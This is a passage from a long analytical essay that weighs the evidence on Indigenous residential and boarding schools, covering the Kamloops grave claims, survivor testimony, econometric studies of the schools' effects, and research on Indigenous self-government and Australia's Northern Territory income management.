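On 27 May 2021 the Tk'emlúps te Secwépemc First Nation announced that a ground-penetrating radar survey had confirmed the remains of 215 children at the former Kamloops school in British Columbia. The survey could not confirm this, because radar detects disturbed soil and cannot show whether a child's body is underneath. The First Nation now calls the possible graves "anomalies", according to Castanet's *Overlapping evidence narrows focus of Kamloops Indian Residential School grave investigation*.

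In February 2026 the First Nation reported that three teams of dogs trained to find human remains had searched independently, and that investigators had also scanned the ground with lasers. Investigators had ruled out some areas, but in several others the results overlapped with the radar survey, and some of the signals there were said to "resemble burials". The overlap makes graves more plausible, but nobody had excavated. On 1 October 2026 the news service Blacklock's Reporter wrote that no remains had been recovered. hymie (2026) reprinted the article in *Are We Starting to Make Headway?*, a blog critical of the commission.

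The school's records document at least 51 deaths between 1914 and 1963, according to Castanet's *Tk'emlups chief says plenty done, but still more to investigate*. Nelson Voice's opinion piece *Are Canadians being misled about the fate of residential school children?* reports that Nina Green, an independent researcher, has accounted for all but two of the 51 children on the school's memorial list. Her work on British Columbia also suggests that most children were buried on their home reserves.

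Green's conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada's finding that schools did not usually send bodies home, though families may sometimes have arranged it themselves. If she is right, few of the pupils known to have died are buried in the orchard that investigators searched. Her work cannot rule out deaths that the school never recorded.

Excavation might settle whether the orchard contains graves, but it may never happen. Chief Rosanne Casimir explained that children had come to Kamloops from across the province and that each nation has its own protocols for ancestral remains. The nations might never agree, and could preserve the orchard as a sacred site instead. In *Path forward cannot be rooted in denialism* (2026), the First Nations Summit insists that exhumation is a decision for First Nations and the families. That claim is reasonable, but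 the same statement refers to "215 unmarked graves" as an established discovery, which they are not. People who are sure there are no graves also lack the evidence to establish that.

Other searches have needed similar care. In June 2021 the Cowessess First Nation reported 751 possible unmarked graves in the cemetery of the Marieval school in Saskatchewan. ABC Color reported that later work showed both pupils and local residents were buried there, including some residents who were not Indigenous. *Unearthing the truth about residential schools* (Azizi Kashi, 2026) quotes Scott Hamilton, an archaeologist who works with a survivors' organisation, complaining that search teams had believed "gee-whiz science was going to solve the problem". The count of 3,201 deaths doesn't depend on these searches, because the commission took it from documents and published it six years before the Kamloops announcement.

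### How far the testimony can be trusted

Critics of the Canadian commission correctly object that its witnesses chose to come forward and that nobody cross-examined them. The settlement barred the commission from holding formal hearings or compelling anyone to testify, and a mandate to document harms was likely to attract people who had suffered them. The settlement's general compensation scheme recognised claims from 78,748 former pupils. Even if every statement to the commission had come from one of these pupils, fewer than 9 per cent of them would have testified. Critics made much the same complaint about the Australian inquiry.

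These problems make it hard to know how common abuse was, but they cast less doubt on whether it happened, because officials described some of it at the time. In 1895 a government agent found a runaway at Red Deer, Alberta, with bruises on his head where a teacher had hit him with a stick. The agent wrote that no white school in Canada would tolerate such conduct for a day. In 1907 an inspector reported two prison cells at the Mohawk Institute in Ontario, and in 1914 a father successfully sued its principal for locking up his daughter for three days.

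Official records show that in 1939 police in British Columbia refused to return runaway boys to the Kuper Island school because they believed someone there was sexually abusing them. Indian Affairs investigated and found that the allegations had merit. Its local official then advised the suspects to leave the province, so they avoided prosecution.

Criminal courts tested other allegations. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada identified more than 45 convictions of former staff for physical or sexual abuse. Arthur Plint, who had supervised boys at the Alberni school, pleaded guilty to 18 counts of indecent assault in 1995. Grollier Hall, where Paul Andrew had enjoyed the gym, had at least one dormitory supervisor in every year between 1958 and 1979 who was later convicted of sexually abusing pupils.

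The settlement also created a separate compensation process for serious abuse, in which adjudicators decided each claim. By January 2015 it had received 37,951 claims, equivalent to about 48 per cent of the former pupils eligible to make one. This percentage could overstate the rate of abuse, because claimants could receive money, a claim is not a proven case, and some claimants had not been residential pupils. It could also understate the rate, because many former pupils felt too ashamed to speak and the total leaves out pupils who died before May 2005. Even with these limits, it is hard to conclude from the claims that abuse was confined to a few schools.

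Later researchers may not be able to check those claims. In 2014 a judge ruled that the compensation records should be kept for fifteen years and then destroyed unless the claimant agreed to preserve them. The commission wanted former pupils to have a real choice, since staff had repeatedly failed to tell them that they could archive their testimony. The records are due to be destroyed in 2027, and *‘There’s Still So Much Truth We Have Yet to Uncover’* (Olsen, 2026) described efforts to save testimony before then as urgent.

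Testimony is the best source for wrongs that statistics on income or health would miss. Charles Hunter drowned in 1974 while attending the Fort Albany school. Without consulting his parents, officials buried him in Moosonee instead of sending him home to Peawanuck. His sister Joyce, who had never met him, campaigned until his body came home in 2011. A death register would show only that Charles had died, not that his parents had no say in where he was buried or what that meant to his sister nearly forty years later.

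Testimony is a poor way to measure the average effect of a policy, and hearing more witnesses would not fix this. People who did well may have stayed away, people in great distress may have been unable to speak, and the dead could not take part. Even a representative group of former pupils would know only the lives they had lived. Starblanket could say that a teacher broke his nose and that sport kept him going, but he could not know how much schooling he would have had, or what work he would have found, if he had grown up at home.

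## Statistical studies of whether the policies brought benefits

Economists have tried to estimate how former pupils would have fared without the boarding schools. Some found that attending the schools led to large gains in graduation and employment. Others found hardly any gains, or found that the pupils benefited but their children were worse off. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers studied different pupils and used different comparison groups.

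### Why a simple comparison misleads

The 1991 Aboriginal Peoples Survey asked Canadian adults whether they had attended a residential school. Feir used answers from people aged 20 to 65 in the four western provinces who belonged to a band and had legal Indian status. About 5,500 had attended and 17,000 had not.

The schools appeared to have failed in all their aims. Former pupils were no more likely to have finished high school than people who had not attended, and 39 per cent had a job, compared with 49 per cent of those who had not attended. Former pupils were also more likely to live in an Aboriginal community and to take part in traditional activities the schools had tried to suppress, such as hunting or visiting a healer.

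But the two groups were different to begin with. The former pupils were 40 years old on average and the others 31. Between those generations, high school had become more common and Aboriginal languages had declined, whatever school a child went to. Officials also chose which children to send, favouring orphans, children from remote or migratory families, and children they considered neglected. Feir cautions that many of the children considered neglected may have had good parents whose customs the officials misunderstood.

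A girl from a remote family that lived by hunting was probably less likely than most to finish high school, wherever she was taught. She was also more likely to be speaking Cree at home thirty years later. If officials sent many girls like her to residential school, a researcher who simply compares those who attended with those who did not will mistake these effects of family background for effects of the school.

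Adjusting for facts recorded in the survey solves only part of the problem. After Feir adjusted for age, sex, ancestry and home community, former pupils were 7 percentage points more likely to have graduated but still 4.5 points less likely to have a job. The survey did not record how traditional a family had been in 1940 or what the local official thought of it, so she could not adjust for either.

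### Church politics as a substitute for a lottery

The usual remedy is an instrumental variable, a factor that changes who was subject to a policy and affects outcomes only through that policy. A lottery for school places would be ideal because winners and losers would be alike on average, so any later difference between them would come from the school. Canada held no such lottery, so Feir needed another factor that affected which children attended residential schools for reasons unrelated to the children themselves.

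She found it in the way the residential schools closed. After 1945 the churches resisted the government's shift to public schools, and the Catholic Church resisted most strongly. In 1965 one priest told his parishioners that Satan was behind the effort to lure Indians away from church schools. But the Catholic Church had less to lose in districts with many Catholics, where it could reach Aboriginal children through other schools and parishes, and residential enrolment fell faster in those districts.

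For each community, Feir multiplied the Catholic share of the surrounding non-Indigenous population in 1941 by the fall in national residential school enrolment since its peak in the 1930s. The result predicts how quickly children in that community stopped going to residential school, without using any information about the children.

This leads to an estimate, as in the following invented example. Suppose residential attendance fell by 30 percentage points between one generation and the next in a heavily Catholic district, but by only 10 points in a mainly Protestant one. Over the same years, graduation rates rose by 10 points in the Catholic district and 14 in the Protestant one. Attendance therefore fell by 20 points more in the Catholic district, and graduation rose by 4 points less. If nothing else differed, attending raised a child's chance of graduating by 4 divided by 20, or 20 percentage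 points.

In her actual model, Feir fitted one equation for attendance and one for the adult outcome together, and estimated how far unrecorded traits affected both. She found that the traits that got children sent to residential school also made them less likely to find work and more likely to stay in an Aboriginal community, which fits the case of the girl from the hunting family. Because she compared older and younger members of the same community, permanent differences between communities, such as distance from a city, don't distort the results. Changes that reached every community at once don't distort them either.

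The weak point is the assumption that nothing else differed. For example, discrimination by employers might have faded at a different pace in Catholic districts, and the estimates would then wrongly attribute the effects to the schools. No statistical test can rule this out. But Feir found that her instrument had little relation to the personal characteristics in the survey. She also got broadly similar results from another instrument, based on the distance to the nearest residential school and whether it was open when the person was of school age.

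### Gains and losses among Canadian pupils

The table sets the simple comparison beside Feir's estimates of what attendance did to the people who attended, using the Catholic instrument.

| Outcome in 1991 | Attended | Did not attend | Estimated effect of attending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished high school | 47.7% | 48.7% | +17.9 points |
| Had a job | 39.4% | 49.2% | +14.5 points |
| Received government transfers | 37.2% | 27.4% | −21.0 points |
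| Lived in an Aboriginal community | 55.9% | 34.8% | −25.3 points |
| Took part in traditional activities | 14.7% | 6.8% | −12.9 points |
| Spoke an Aboriginal language at home | about 20% | not reported | −7.6 points |

The effects are in percentage points, so an effect of 17.9 means that about 18 more pupils in every 100 finished high school than otherwise would have. The simple averages cover everyone in the sample, and the estimates cover about 10,000 people from 108 bands. These figures come from the 2013 working paper. Feir again concluded in the 2016 version, published in the *Canadian Journal of Economics*, that the average school had substantial effects on both economic and cultural assimilation.

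Writing about the same research for ICT, a news outlet that covers Indigenous affairs, the economist Randall Akee gave larger figures, reporting that attendance raised graduation by 38 per cent and employment by 30 per cent. Those are relative changes. The working paper's estimate for graduation, averaged over the whole sample, is 18.1 percentage points, which is 38 per cent of the former pupils' graduation rate of 47.7 per cent.

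All these estimates are rough. Based on the standard errors, the effect on graduation could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 31 points, and the plausible ranges for language and traditional activities include no effect. Feir's estimate of the language loss also rose from 8 points to 31 when the sample was limited to people under 49 and the controls for geography were looser.

She ran another check with the 1991 census, which covers more communities but did not ask who had attended residential school. People whose nearest residential school was open during their school years had a graduation rate 8.7 percentage points higher. Only about one person in five attended because the local school was open. If the whole difference came from those people, attending must have raised their chances of graduating by more than 40 percentage points, which is hard to believe.

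Feir suggests that pupils' relatives and neighbours may have benefited too, or that people may have misreported their attendance in the survey, making the main estimate too low. Alternatively, places with an open school may have had other advantages. In her data, non-Indigenous employment tended to be higher around these communities. However, non-Indigenous people living near an open school were no more likely to graduate or find work. The direction of the economic effect seems much more certain than its size.

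### What the alternative was

Whether this counts as a success for the schools depends on what the pupils would have had instead. Some would have gone to a day school on the reserve, which often belonged to the same churches and had the same shortages of money and qualified teachers. Others would have gone to a public school, where teachers sent Aboriginal children home for being "dirty", though many families had no bath. Some of these pupils spent two hours on the bus each way. Many communities had no high school within reach, so anyone there who wanted a diploma had to board somewhere.

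Access to a high school doesn't seem to explain the whole gain. When Feir looked only at people who had reached grade 10, she still estimated that residential pupils were about 18 percentage points more likely to graduate, although this estimate is less precise.

Feir's most revealing comparison was between residential pupils and other children who had lived away from home while they went to school, mostly in white foster families or boarding homes. The residential pupils were about 20 percentage points less likely to finish high school and 13 points less likely to have a job. They were also about 18 points more likely to speak an Aboriginal language at home. The group was small and the economic estimates are imprecise, but Feir concluded that the schools affected pupils mainly by taking them out of their families and communities. Being with other Aboriginal children at school may even have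 protected some languages that the staff were trying to suppress.

In this study, the gains seem to have come from taking children away from home, which many parents objected to, and apparently not from the schools' teaching and discipline. This is awkward for defenders of the schools, who would like to credit the teaching and discipline, and for critics who might prefer to believe that removal could never improve children's prospects.

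The averages also obscure how terrible some schools were. For each school and decade, Feir divided the number of approved abuse claims by the number of pupils. Former pupils of the worst one per cent by this measure were 48 percentage points less likely to have a job than other former pupils, a gap far larger than the average gain. She calls this evidence suggestive, because only about 70 people in the survey fell into this group and their graduation rate hardly differed from that of other former pupils.

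None of these comparisons involves a school that an Indigenous nation ran for its own children. Until the late 1960s, Aboriginal parents in Canada had no active choice in their children's education, so outsiders controlled the residential schools, day schools and public schools. The Cherokee schools that Davin heard about in 1879 showed that another system was possible, but western Canada had no similar schools for economists to study.

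The estimated gain from a policy depends on the alternative used for comparison, so a gain over one alternative doesn't show that the policy was better than another. Suppose a residential school raised a girl's chance of graduating from 30 to 48 per cent, a gain of 18 percentage points. The government's choice of school would still have left her 12 points worse off if a properly funded high school under her own band's control would have raised her chance to 60 per cent, but 8 points better off if the band's school would have raised it only to 40 per cent.

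### American pupils in 1910 and their reservations today

Research on the United States covers earlier pupils, and its results are less consistent. *The long-term effects of American Indian boarding schools* (Gregg, 2018) found that reservations which sent a larger share of their pupils to off-reservation boarding schools between 1911 and 1932 now have higher graduation rates and incomes, less poverty, smaller families and more people who speak only English.

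A reservation that was already better off might have sent more children away, so Gregg also used the distance to the nearest off-reservation school that later closed as an instrumental variable. The results held up. Using only closed schools is sensible because a school that was still open could be raising local incomes today by teaching and employing people.

Even so, a reservation's average income doesn't measure the income of its former pupils or their descendants. The figures leave out pupils who never came back, along with their families. The instrument could also mislead if schools tended to be near railways or towns, since reservations near those places might have prospered anyway.

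Maruthiah (2024), in *Coercive Assimilation Policy and Ethnic Identification Across Generations*, studied people much closer to their schooldays. He matched about three-quarters of the Native Americans in the 1910 census to their home reservations and determined when distant boarding schools first recruited from each reservation. He could then compare people who were already too old for school when the recruiters arrived with their younger neighbours. Because recruitment began in different years on different reservations, he could control for lasting differences between reservations and for changes that affected everyone of the same age.

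He found few economic benefits, but the schools did change how people lived. People in the generation that the recruiters reached were more likely to speak English, marry white Americans and give their children Western names. In 1920, census-takers, who judged a person's race for themselves, were also more likely to record them as white.

The pattern reversed in the next generation. By 1940, the adult children of these families were more likely than their contemporaries to live in rural areas and less likely to have a white spouse or be recorded as white in the census. Maruthiah could reliably track only men between censuses because most women changed their names when they married.

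He explains the reversal as resistance by parents who had been through the schools. Chauncey Yellow Robe, a Lakota from South Dakota, spoke no English when he arrived at Carlisle in 1883. He graduated in 1894, settled in Rapid City and married a white American. Pratt would presumably have counted him a success. But Yellow Robe also made a point of teaching his daughters about the Lakota language and customs, and he joined the Society of American Indians, the first civil rights organisation run by Native Americans. His eldest daughter, Rosebud, became a well-known folklorist.

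Some of Maruthiah's other evidence fits this explanation. The reversal was stronger on reservations with a single tribe or band, where people could presumably organise more easily. Former pupils of five boarding schools were also more likely to join the Society. However, those who joined may have been unusual before they went to school. Anyone who wanted to organise across tribes would also have found it useful to speak English and know people from other reservations. The evidence for the reversal is therefore stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

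Timing may help explain why reservations could gain in the long run when the pupils did not. Many of the people in the 1910 census had left school before 1900 and may have had little chance to use what they had learned, whereas the Canadians in Feir's sample started work from the 1940s onwards, when a diploma was probably worth more. A reservation might also benefit slowly from having more English speakers, even if the first of them earned no more than their neighbours. The choice of measures could also matter, because Maruthiah relied on indicators such as whether people were in the labour force, which would miss a rise in pay.

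### Health, and the people missing from the surveys

Children who are hungry, sick or overworked tend to grow less, so adult height is a useful record of childhood conditions. *Indian Residential Schools, Height, and Body Mass Post-1930* (Auld and Feir, 2019) estimated that attending a Canadian residential school added between half an inch and an inch to adult height and lowered average body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height, by about 0.8. Former pupils were also less likely to be severely obese, underweight or diabetic. A journal version of the study was published as *Indian residential schools* (Feir and Auld, 2021).

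These gains can be consistent with the hunger that former pupils described, because only people born after about 1960 gained much. At one school before 1957, children were living on about 1,500 calories a day, mostly bread and potatoes. By the time those born after about 1960 went to school, the government had increased funding, banned child labour in the schools and sent dietitians to inspect the kitchens.

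The schools had also begun to take in children who needed medical care. Under admission rules from 1969, a child with a chronic condition could live at a residence if regular treatment was hard to get at home. Such a child may well have ended up healthier, but she had to leave her family because the government had not provided medical care where they lived. Auld and Feir conclude that people would be healthier today if the government had improved conditions sooner, either inside the schools or outside them.

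Their findings about weight also conflict with those of another economist, Maggie Jones. She measured the effect of having a residential school open within 500 kilometres for an extra year of a person's schooling. According to Auld and Feir, she found no effect on body weight, though they group her with the researchers who found gains in education and work but losses in language and culture.

These surveys of adults exclude children who died at school, which affects every average. Suppose 100 children enter a school, ten die there and 45 of the survivors graduate. A survey of the survivors will put the graduation rate at 50 per cent, although only 45 per cent of the children who entered graduated. If the ten who died were smaller and sicker than the rest, their absence will also raise the measured average height of the school's pupils.

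Feir's oldest subjects were born in 1926, and the study of height starts with people born in 1930. Both studies therefore largely miss the decades when the schools were deadliest, though they include people who were pupils in the early 1940s, when death rates were still high. The studies omit children who died at home as well as those who died at school, so nobody can say exactly how much the omission makes the schools look better than they were.

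The 1991 survey also left out people who were in prison or homeless, and anyone who had died as an adult. If bad experiences at school led some pupils to alcohol abuse, prison or an early death, the estimates for employment and health are too favourable.

Health researchers have mostly reached more negative conclusions. *Residential schools and the effects on Indigenous health and well-being in Canada* (Wilk, Maltby and Cooke, 2017) reviews 61 studies. Together, the studies link attendance, or having a parent or grandparent who attended, to chronic and infectious disease, depression, addiction and suicidal thoughts. Sample sizes ranged from 1 to 51,080 people. The review summarizes the range of research but doesn't assess its quality.

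Some of the studies found little or no link between attending residential school and poor health. Among 874 First Nations people in Saskatchewan, former pupils were slightly more likely to have diabetes, but the difference could have been due to chance. A survey of 2,571 Inuit linked attendance to mental distress in men but not in women. Selection is also a problem. If officials sent more children from poor or grieving families, those children might have had worse health as adults even if they had never attended.

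A later and larger study, *Intergenerational residential school attendance and increased substance use among First Nation adults* (Toombs, Lund and colleagues, 2023), analysed a 2017 survey of 10,030 First Nations people living off reserve. People who had attended residential school, or whose parents or grandparents had, rated their physical and mental health lower than others did. Family attendance was also associated with heavier substance use, though the link varied by substance and sex.

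Former pupils and their descendants were no more likely to have a mental health diagnosis, but people who don't see a doctor aren't diagnosed. A bigger concern is that the sample includes only people living off reserve. If attendance led some people to leave their communities, as Feir's estimates suggest, the sample includes former pupils who left because of the schools but excludes those who returned to live on reserve.

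The two bodies of research conflict less than they appear to, because they mostly measure different outcomes. A person who was well fed as a teenager can still be depressed in middle age. Auld and Feir found, in the same data, that attendance reduced diabetes but also made people less likely to describe their health as good or excellent.

### The pupils' children

Children of educated parents tend to do better at school, but this may not have been true for children whose mothers attended Canada's residential schools. *The Intergenerational Effect of Forcible Assimilation Policy on Education* (Feir 2015) used a 2001 survey in which mothers answered questions about children aged seven to fifteen. To account for family background, the study used information on whether the mother's siblings had also attended a residential school.

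Children whose mothers had attended were healthier in several ways. For instance, they were 5 percentage points less likely to have had a recent injury and 6 points more likely to have been breastfed. But they were 5 or 6 points more likely to have been suspended or expelled, and 12.5 points less likely to enjoy school almost all of the time. They won fewer awards and got on worse with their teachers.

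The mothers who had attended were no worse off than the others, so poverty is not an obvious explanation. Feir suspects that the mothers who had attended took more care over their children's health but had come to distrust Western education, and that their children picked up this distrust. In support of this, she found the problems at school only among children who were not learning an Aboriginal language from their teachers.

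The pattern is striking but could have other causes. A school that teaches Cree may also have more Aboriginal staff and be slower to suspend Aboriginal pupils. The information also came from the mothers, and a mother who disliked her own school might be quicker to notice that her child was unhappy. This could affect her answer about whether the child enjoys school, but she is less likely to imagine or overlook a suspension.

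A government that judged the schools only by their graduates would have missed these effects. It would also have missed the American reversal, which appeared only after the pupils' children had grown up. In both countries the later effect was contrary to what officials had hoped for. Davin, for example, wanted to weaken the influence of parents, and he doesn't seem to have considered how his pupils might later influence their own children.

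### Gains and justification

It is no longer credible that Canada's residential schools improved nobody's prospects. Feir's estimates may be too high, but many people who attended from the 1930s onwards probably got diplomas and jobs that they would have missed under the other arrangements available. Anyone who condemns the schools purely because they failed has to account for these gains. The evidence is much weaker for earlier pupils, and gains in the 1950s can't justify the compulsory attendance law of 1920.

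The gains do not by themselves establish a net benefit. That would require deciding how many diplomas make up for the loss of a Cree speaker, and a survey cannot settle that question. The loss also affects people other than the pupils. When one person stops speaking Cree, her grandmother and neighbours have one fewer person to speak it with, so they are worse off even if they never attended the school. Moving to the city may also be a loss to the community even when the person wanted to go. An official and a parent who accept all the same figures could therefore disagree about whether the result was an improvement.

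Akee, who is Native Hawaiian, found the results disheartening for the generations who went through the schools. But he argued in his article for ICT that if a curriculum can change people this much, tribal leaders should take control of it and use it to revive their languages and build up their nations. He did not object to education itself, and neither did Peter Kelly, who had asked Scott for better schooling in 1923.

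Requests like Kelly's make it harder to justify the compulsion by its results. A good outcome supports the use of force only if people could not have had it without force. Canada never found out whether they could, because it did not offer Aboriginal parents a well-funded high school near home, under their own control, and see how many sent their children. Some parents might have refused even that, and their children might have been poorer for it. Whether the gain would have justified overruling those parents is a moral question that better statistics cannot answer.

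## Statistical studies of Indigenous self-government and of later imposed programmes

Since the 1970s, many Indigenous communities in Canada and the United States have taken over schools, clinics, forestry and other services from outside officials. Researchers have compared some of these communities with others that had less control, to see whether people live better when they run their own affairs.

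### Youth suicide in British Columbia

Between 1987 and 1992, young Aboriginal people in British Columbia killed themselves at a rate of about 108 per 100,000 a year, compared with 24 for all young people in the province. The rate varied widely between bands, the local communities that Canadian law recognises. *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (Chandler and Lalonde, 1998) found that 111 of the province's 196 bands had no youth suicides in the five years it studied.

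The psychologists Chandler and Lalonde already thought that most people who feel suicidal hold back because they care about the person they will become, and that someone who sees no link between their past, present and future selves loses this reason to hold back. They and their co-workers had interviewed about 50 suicidal adolescents, and more than four in five could not explain how they remained the same person over time. Chandler and Lalonde suspected that a community cut off from its own past and future would put its young people at similar risk.

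To test this, they used government records and calls to band offices to score each band on six markers.

| Marker | What counted | Suicide rate with it | Suicide rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-government | Unusual success in securing legal independence | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| Land claims | Early steps to secure title to traditional land | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Education | Most pupils attended a band-run school | 71.1 | 116.2 |
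| Health | Some direct control, such as funding for permanent staff | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| Police and fire | Substantial control, judged largely by who owned the fire equipment | 99.0 | 123.7 |
| Culture | A building set aside for cultural use | 99.4 | 128.7 |

Bands with none of the six markers had 137.5 suicides a year per 100,000 people aged 15 to 24, and bands with all six had none.

There were 97 deaths in total, so some of these rates depend on very few people. About 2,200 young people lived in self-governing communities, where the rate of 18.2 represents two deaths in five years. At the rate found elsewhere, there would have been about 13. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that gap, but the rate of zero in bands with all six markers is weaker evidence than it looks. If those bands had 500 young people between them, they would have had about three suicides in five years at the average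 Aboriginal rate, and would have had none about one time in fifteen by chance.

A second round of data makes chance a less likely explanation. In *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations*, Chandler and Lalonde extended the work to 1993 to 2000. Each marker was again associated with a lower suicide rate, and mostly the same communities were affected or unaffected by suicide as before. They added two markers, a band council with a majority of women and local control of child and family services, and found no youth suicides in bands with all eight.

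They also tested poverty, the most obvious rival explanation. An index that combined unemployment, crowding, education and similar measures had almost no relation to suicide rates (a correlation of 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match). The measures were crude, and nearly all the communities were poor, so this doesn't show that poverty has no effect.

A harder objection is that something else, such as good leaders or trust between families, may help a community both to win control and to look after its young people. The cause could also run the other way. A community that has just buried several teenagers has less energy for negotiating with ministries, and governments may have been readier to hand services to bands that seemed to be coping. Chandler and Lalonde accept that the link may not be causal. Following the same bands before and after they gained control would be a better test, although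 something else could have changed at the same time.

Self-governing bands nearly always had most of the other markers too, so we can't tell from the studies whether a band council's legal powers matter more than the band's school or cultural centre.

### Tribal control in the United States

Until 1975, federal employees ran most public services on American reservations. The Indian Self-Determination and Education Assistance Act of that year lets a tribe take over a federal programme, such as a clinic or a police force, under a contract. The government pays the tribe roughly what it would have spent itself, and can refuse a contract only on limited grounds. A tribe can choose to leave a programme under federal management or return it later. Later amendments let some tribes combine programmes and move money between them.

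Tribes still depended on Congress for funding and on federal agencies for much else. The 1989 *Final Report and Legislative Recommendations* of the Senate Special Committee on Investigations described fraud, corruption and mismanagement throughout the institutions meant to serve Indians. The committee proposed negotiated agreements that would "abolish federal paternalism but ensure full federal support".

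Forestry was a good test of whether tribal management worked better, because timber has a price. *Tribal Self-Governance and Forest Management at the Hoopa Valley Indian Reservation* reports sixteen million forested acres on 214 reservations, which brought in over $465 million and supported 40,000 jobs in 1991. Krepps and Caves (1992), in *Bureaucrats and Indians*, treated the federal forester as an agent who looks after someone else's property. His salary doesn't depend on what the tribe earns from its trees, and the tribe can't dismiss him as it could a forester it employed itself.

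Krepps and Caves compared reservations by how much forestry work tribal employees had taken over from federal employees. Where tribes did more of the work, each worker produced more and the timber sold for higher prices. The main alternative explanation is that tribes chose whether to take over, and those with trained foresters or valuable timber had the most to gain from doing so and might have done well anyway. A large harvest is also an incomplete measure of success if a tribe wants to keep its forest.

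Nobody has a reliable estimate of the 1975 law's overall effect, because it applied to every tribe at once and left no group without it for comparison. Reservation incomes rose faster than the national average in the 1990s, but tribal casinos spread during the same years and may explain some of the rise.

Stephen Cornell and Joseph Kalt, who helped found a Harvard research project on reservation economies, believed that a tribe needed control over its own affairs to develop, but that this was not enough. In their view, the tribe also needed capable institutions, such as courts that politicians could not overrule, and these had to fit its members' ideas about who should hold power. They compared data from dozens of reservations and found better economic results where the tribal constitution limited what politicians could do.

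Cornell and Kalt's best-known comparison is between two tribes with similar constitutions, based on federal advice and providing for a strong elected chairman. The White Mountain Apache in Arizona had a tradition of powerful individual leaders and built successful timber and skiing businesses. The Oglala Lakota at Pine Ridge, South Dakota, had traditionally spread authority among local groups. Their government was unstable, and unemployment was much higher than among the Apache. Natural resources could explain much of the difference, since Pine Ridge is poorly suited to a ski resort. Hindsight may also bias the comparison, because a researcher who knows which tribe prospered can usually find some tradition that its constitution suited.

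Dippel (2014) measured a related mismatch in *Forced Coexistence and Economic Development*. In the nineteenth century, the US government often put several bands on one reservation under a single government. The bands usually shared a language and culture but had previously governed themselves separately. Dippel identified these cases by combining anthropological records of how politically united each tribe had been with historical records of which bands went to each reservation.

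Reservations that combined several bands are 30 per cent poorer today. The result holds when Dippel compares only reservations of the same tribe, so differences between, say, Apache and Sioux traditions can't account for it. But officials may have crowded bands together where the land was worst or settlers were most aggressive. Dippel therefore used mining rushes as an instrumental variable, because they gave the government a reason to concentrate bands on fewer reservations whatever the bands were like. However, the rushes might also have lowered later incomes more directly, for example if the bands lost their best land.

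Mixing groups by force does not always have such bad effects. In *Ethnic Diversity, Historical Economic Exchange, and Development*, Artiles (2026) studied Peru, where colonial authorities forcibly resettled native populations in the sixteenth century. Ethnically diverse settlements have done better in the long run where the groups had a history of exchanging crops. A colonial official could in principle have used this finding to plan better resettlements without asking the people who had to move.

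Dippel's result is still a warning about giving power to a "community" that outsiders have defined. The bands on a combined reservation are legally self-governing, but they did not choose which other bands to govern with.

### Income management in the Northern Territory

In June 2007 the Australian government announced emergency measures for remote Aboriginal communities in the Northern Territory, after an official report on child sexual abuse there. The package included alcohol bans, more police, health checks for children and changes to housing and land. Its central measure was income management, which restricted how people could spend their welfare payments. The government suspended part of the Racial Discrimination Act because the measures covered only Aboriginal communities. *The Effect of Quarantining Welfare on School Attendance in Indigenous Communities* (Cobb-Clark, Kettlewell and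 colleagues, 2021) reports that officials introduced income management without substantive community input.

People kept the same total payment, but half of it went into a separate account. They could use this half for food, rent, clothing and other essentials, but could not withdraw it as cash or spend it on alcohol, tobacco, gambling or pornography. At first they had to arrange the spending with a government case officer and shop at approved stores. A debit card became available in September 2008, near the end of the rollout.

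Protecting children from harm by adults is not paternalism toward the adults, but the policy also covered pensioners and parents who had done nothing wrong. About three-quarters of adults in the affected communities came under it at some point during the rollout, and only 3 per cent of those it covered got an exemption.

The rule could change what a household bought only if the household had been spending less than half its benefits on essentials. A family that already spent 70 per cent on food and rent could keep buying the same things, though paying for them would be more difficult. Survey data suggest that most low-income households in the Territory were in this position, though the survey did not cover very remote communities.

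The government started income management in September 2007 and took thirteen months to extend it to all 73 communities and ten town camps. Researchers could therefore measure its effect by comparing pregnant women already living under the policy with women due at the same time in communities it had not yet reached. Doyle, Schurer and Silburn (2020), in *Unintended Consequences of Welfare Reform*, compared about a thousand babies in this way, adjusting for lasting differences between communities and for the seasons. In the year before the rollout, average birthweights in the communities reached early and those reached late had differed by only 10 grams.

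Doyle and colleagues concluded in the version published in the *Journal of Health Economics* that exposure to the policy before birth reduced average birthweight by 85 grams, or nearly 3 per cent, and raised the risk of low birthweight (under 2,500 grams) by 3 percentage points. About 14 per cent of babies in these communities had been below that weight in the year before the policy. The researchers had expected better-fed mothers to have heavier babies.

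The earlier working paper put the loss at 95 grams, with a margin of error that just reached zero. As a check, Doyle and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the policy had started one, two or three years earlier. They found no reliable effect for any of those dates, so a decline already under way is an unlikely explanation.

Cobb-Clark and colleagues applied the same approach to daily school attendance, which many had hoped the policy would improve. Attendance fell by an average of 3 percentage points in the first five months, a relative drop of 4.7 per cent. It then returned to its previous level but never rose above it. Students who had attended more regularly than most also missed more school.

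The main weakness of both studies is that the order of the rollout was not random. A community generally needed an approved store, welfare staff and a police presence before the policy could begin, and such places might have been changing in other ways. However, the characteristics that Cobb-Clark and colleagues could measure explained less than a tenth of the variation in timing. The comparison also ends once every community has the policy, so the studies are good evidence about its introduction but poor evidence about living under it for years. They also don't test the extra police or the alcohol bans.

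### Bad administration or compulsion

The most likely cause of the harm is that people could not get at their money. The government set aside half of each recipient's payment, which they could not spend until they had met a case officer to agree on a spending plan. Two months after the rollout began, about half of recipients had not done this. A year in, about a fifth of the set-aside money still had no agreed use. Doyle and colleagues found no clear change in smoking, drinking or access to medical care that would explain the lower birth weights. In a 2018 version of the attendance study, Cobb-Clark and colleagues found that the drop in attendance almost disappeared once the programme's administration became more flexible.

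One informal aim of the policy was to protect women from relatives who pressed them for money, a practice known locally as "humbugging". According to the Australian broadcaster SBS, Stefanie Schurer, an economist on both teams, said that mothers instead faced more of these demands and that reports of arguments between parents increased. In a University of Sydney news release (2017), her colleague Sven Silburn said the researchers did not know whether to blame the policy, its administration or people's resentment at having no choice.

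What officials should learn from the episode depends on whether blocked payments or resentment caused the harm. Better administrators could have avoided harm from blocked payments without asking anyone's permission, though residents might well have warned them about the stores and the missed appointments. If resentment was the cause, the lack of consent itself contributed to the harm, and officials had a practical reason to seek agreement.

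### The Aboriginal case for intervention

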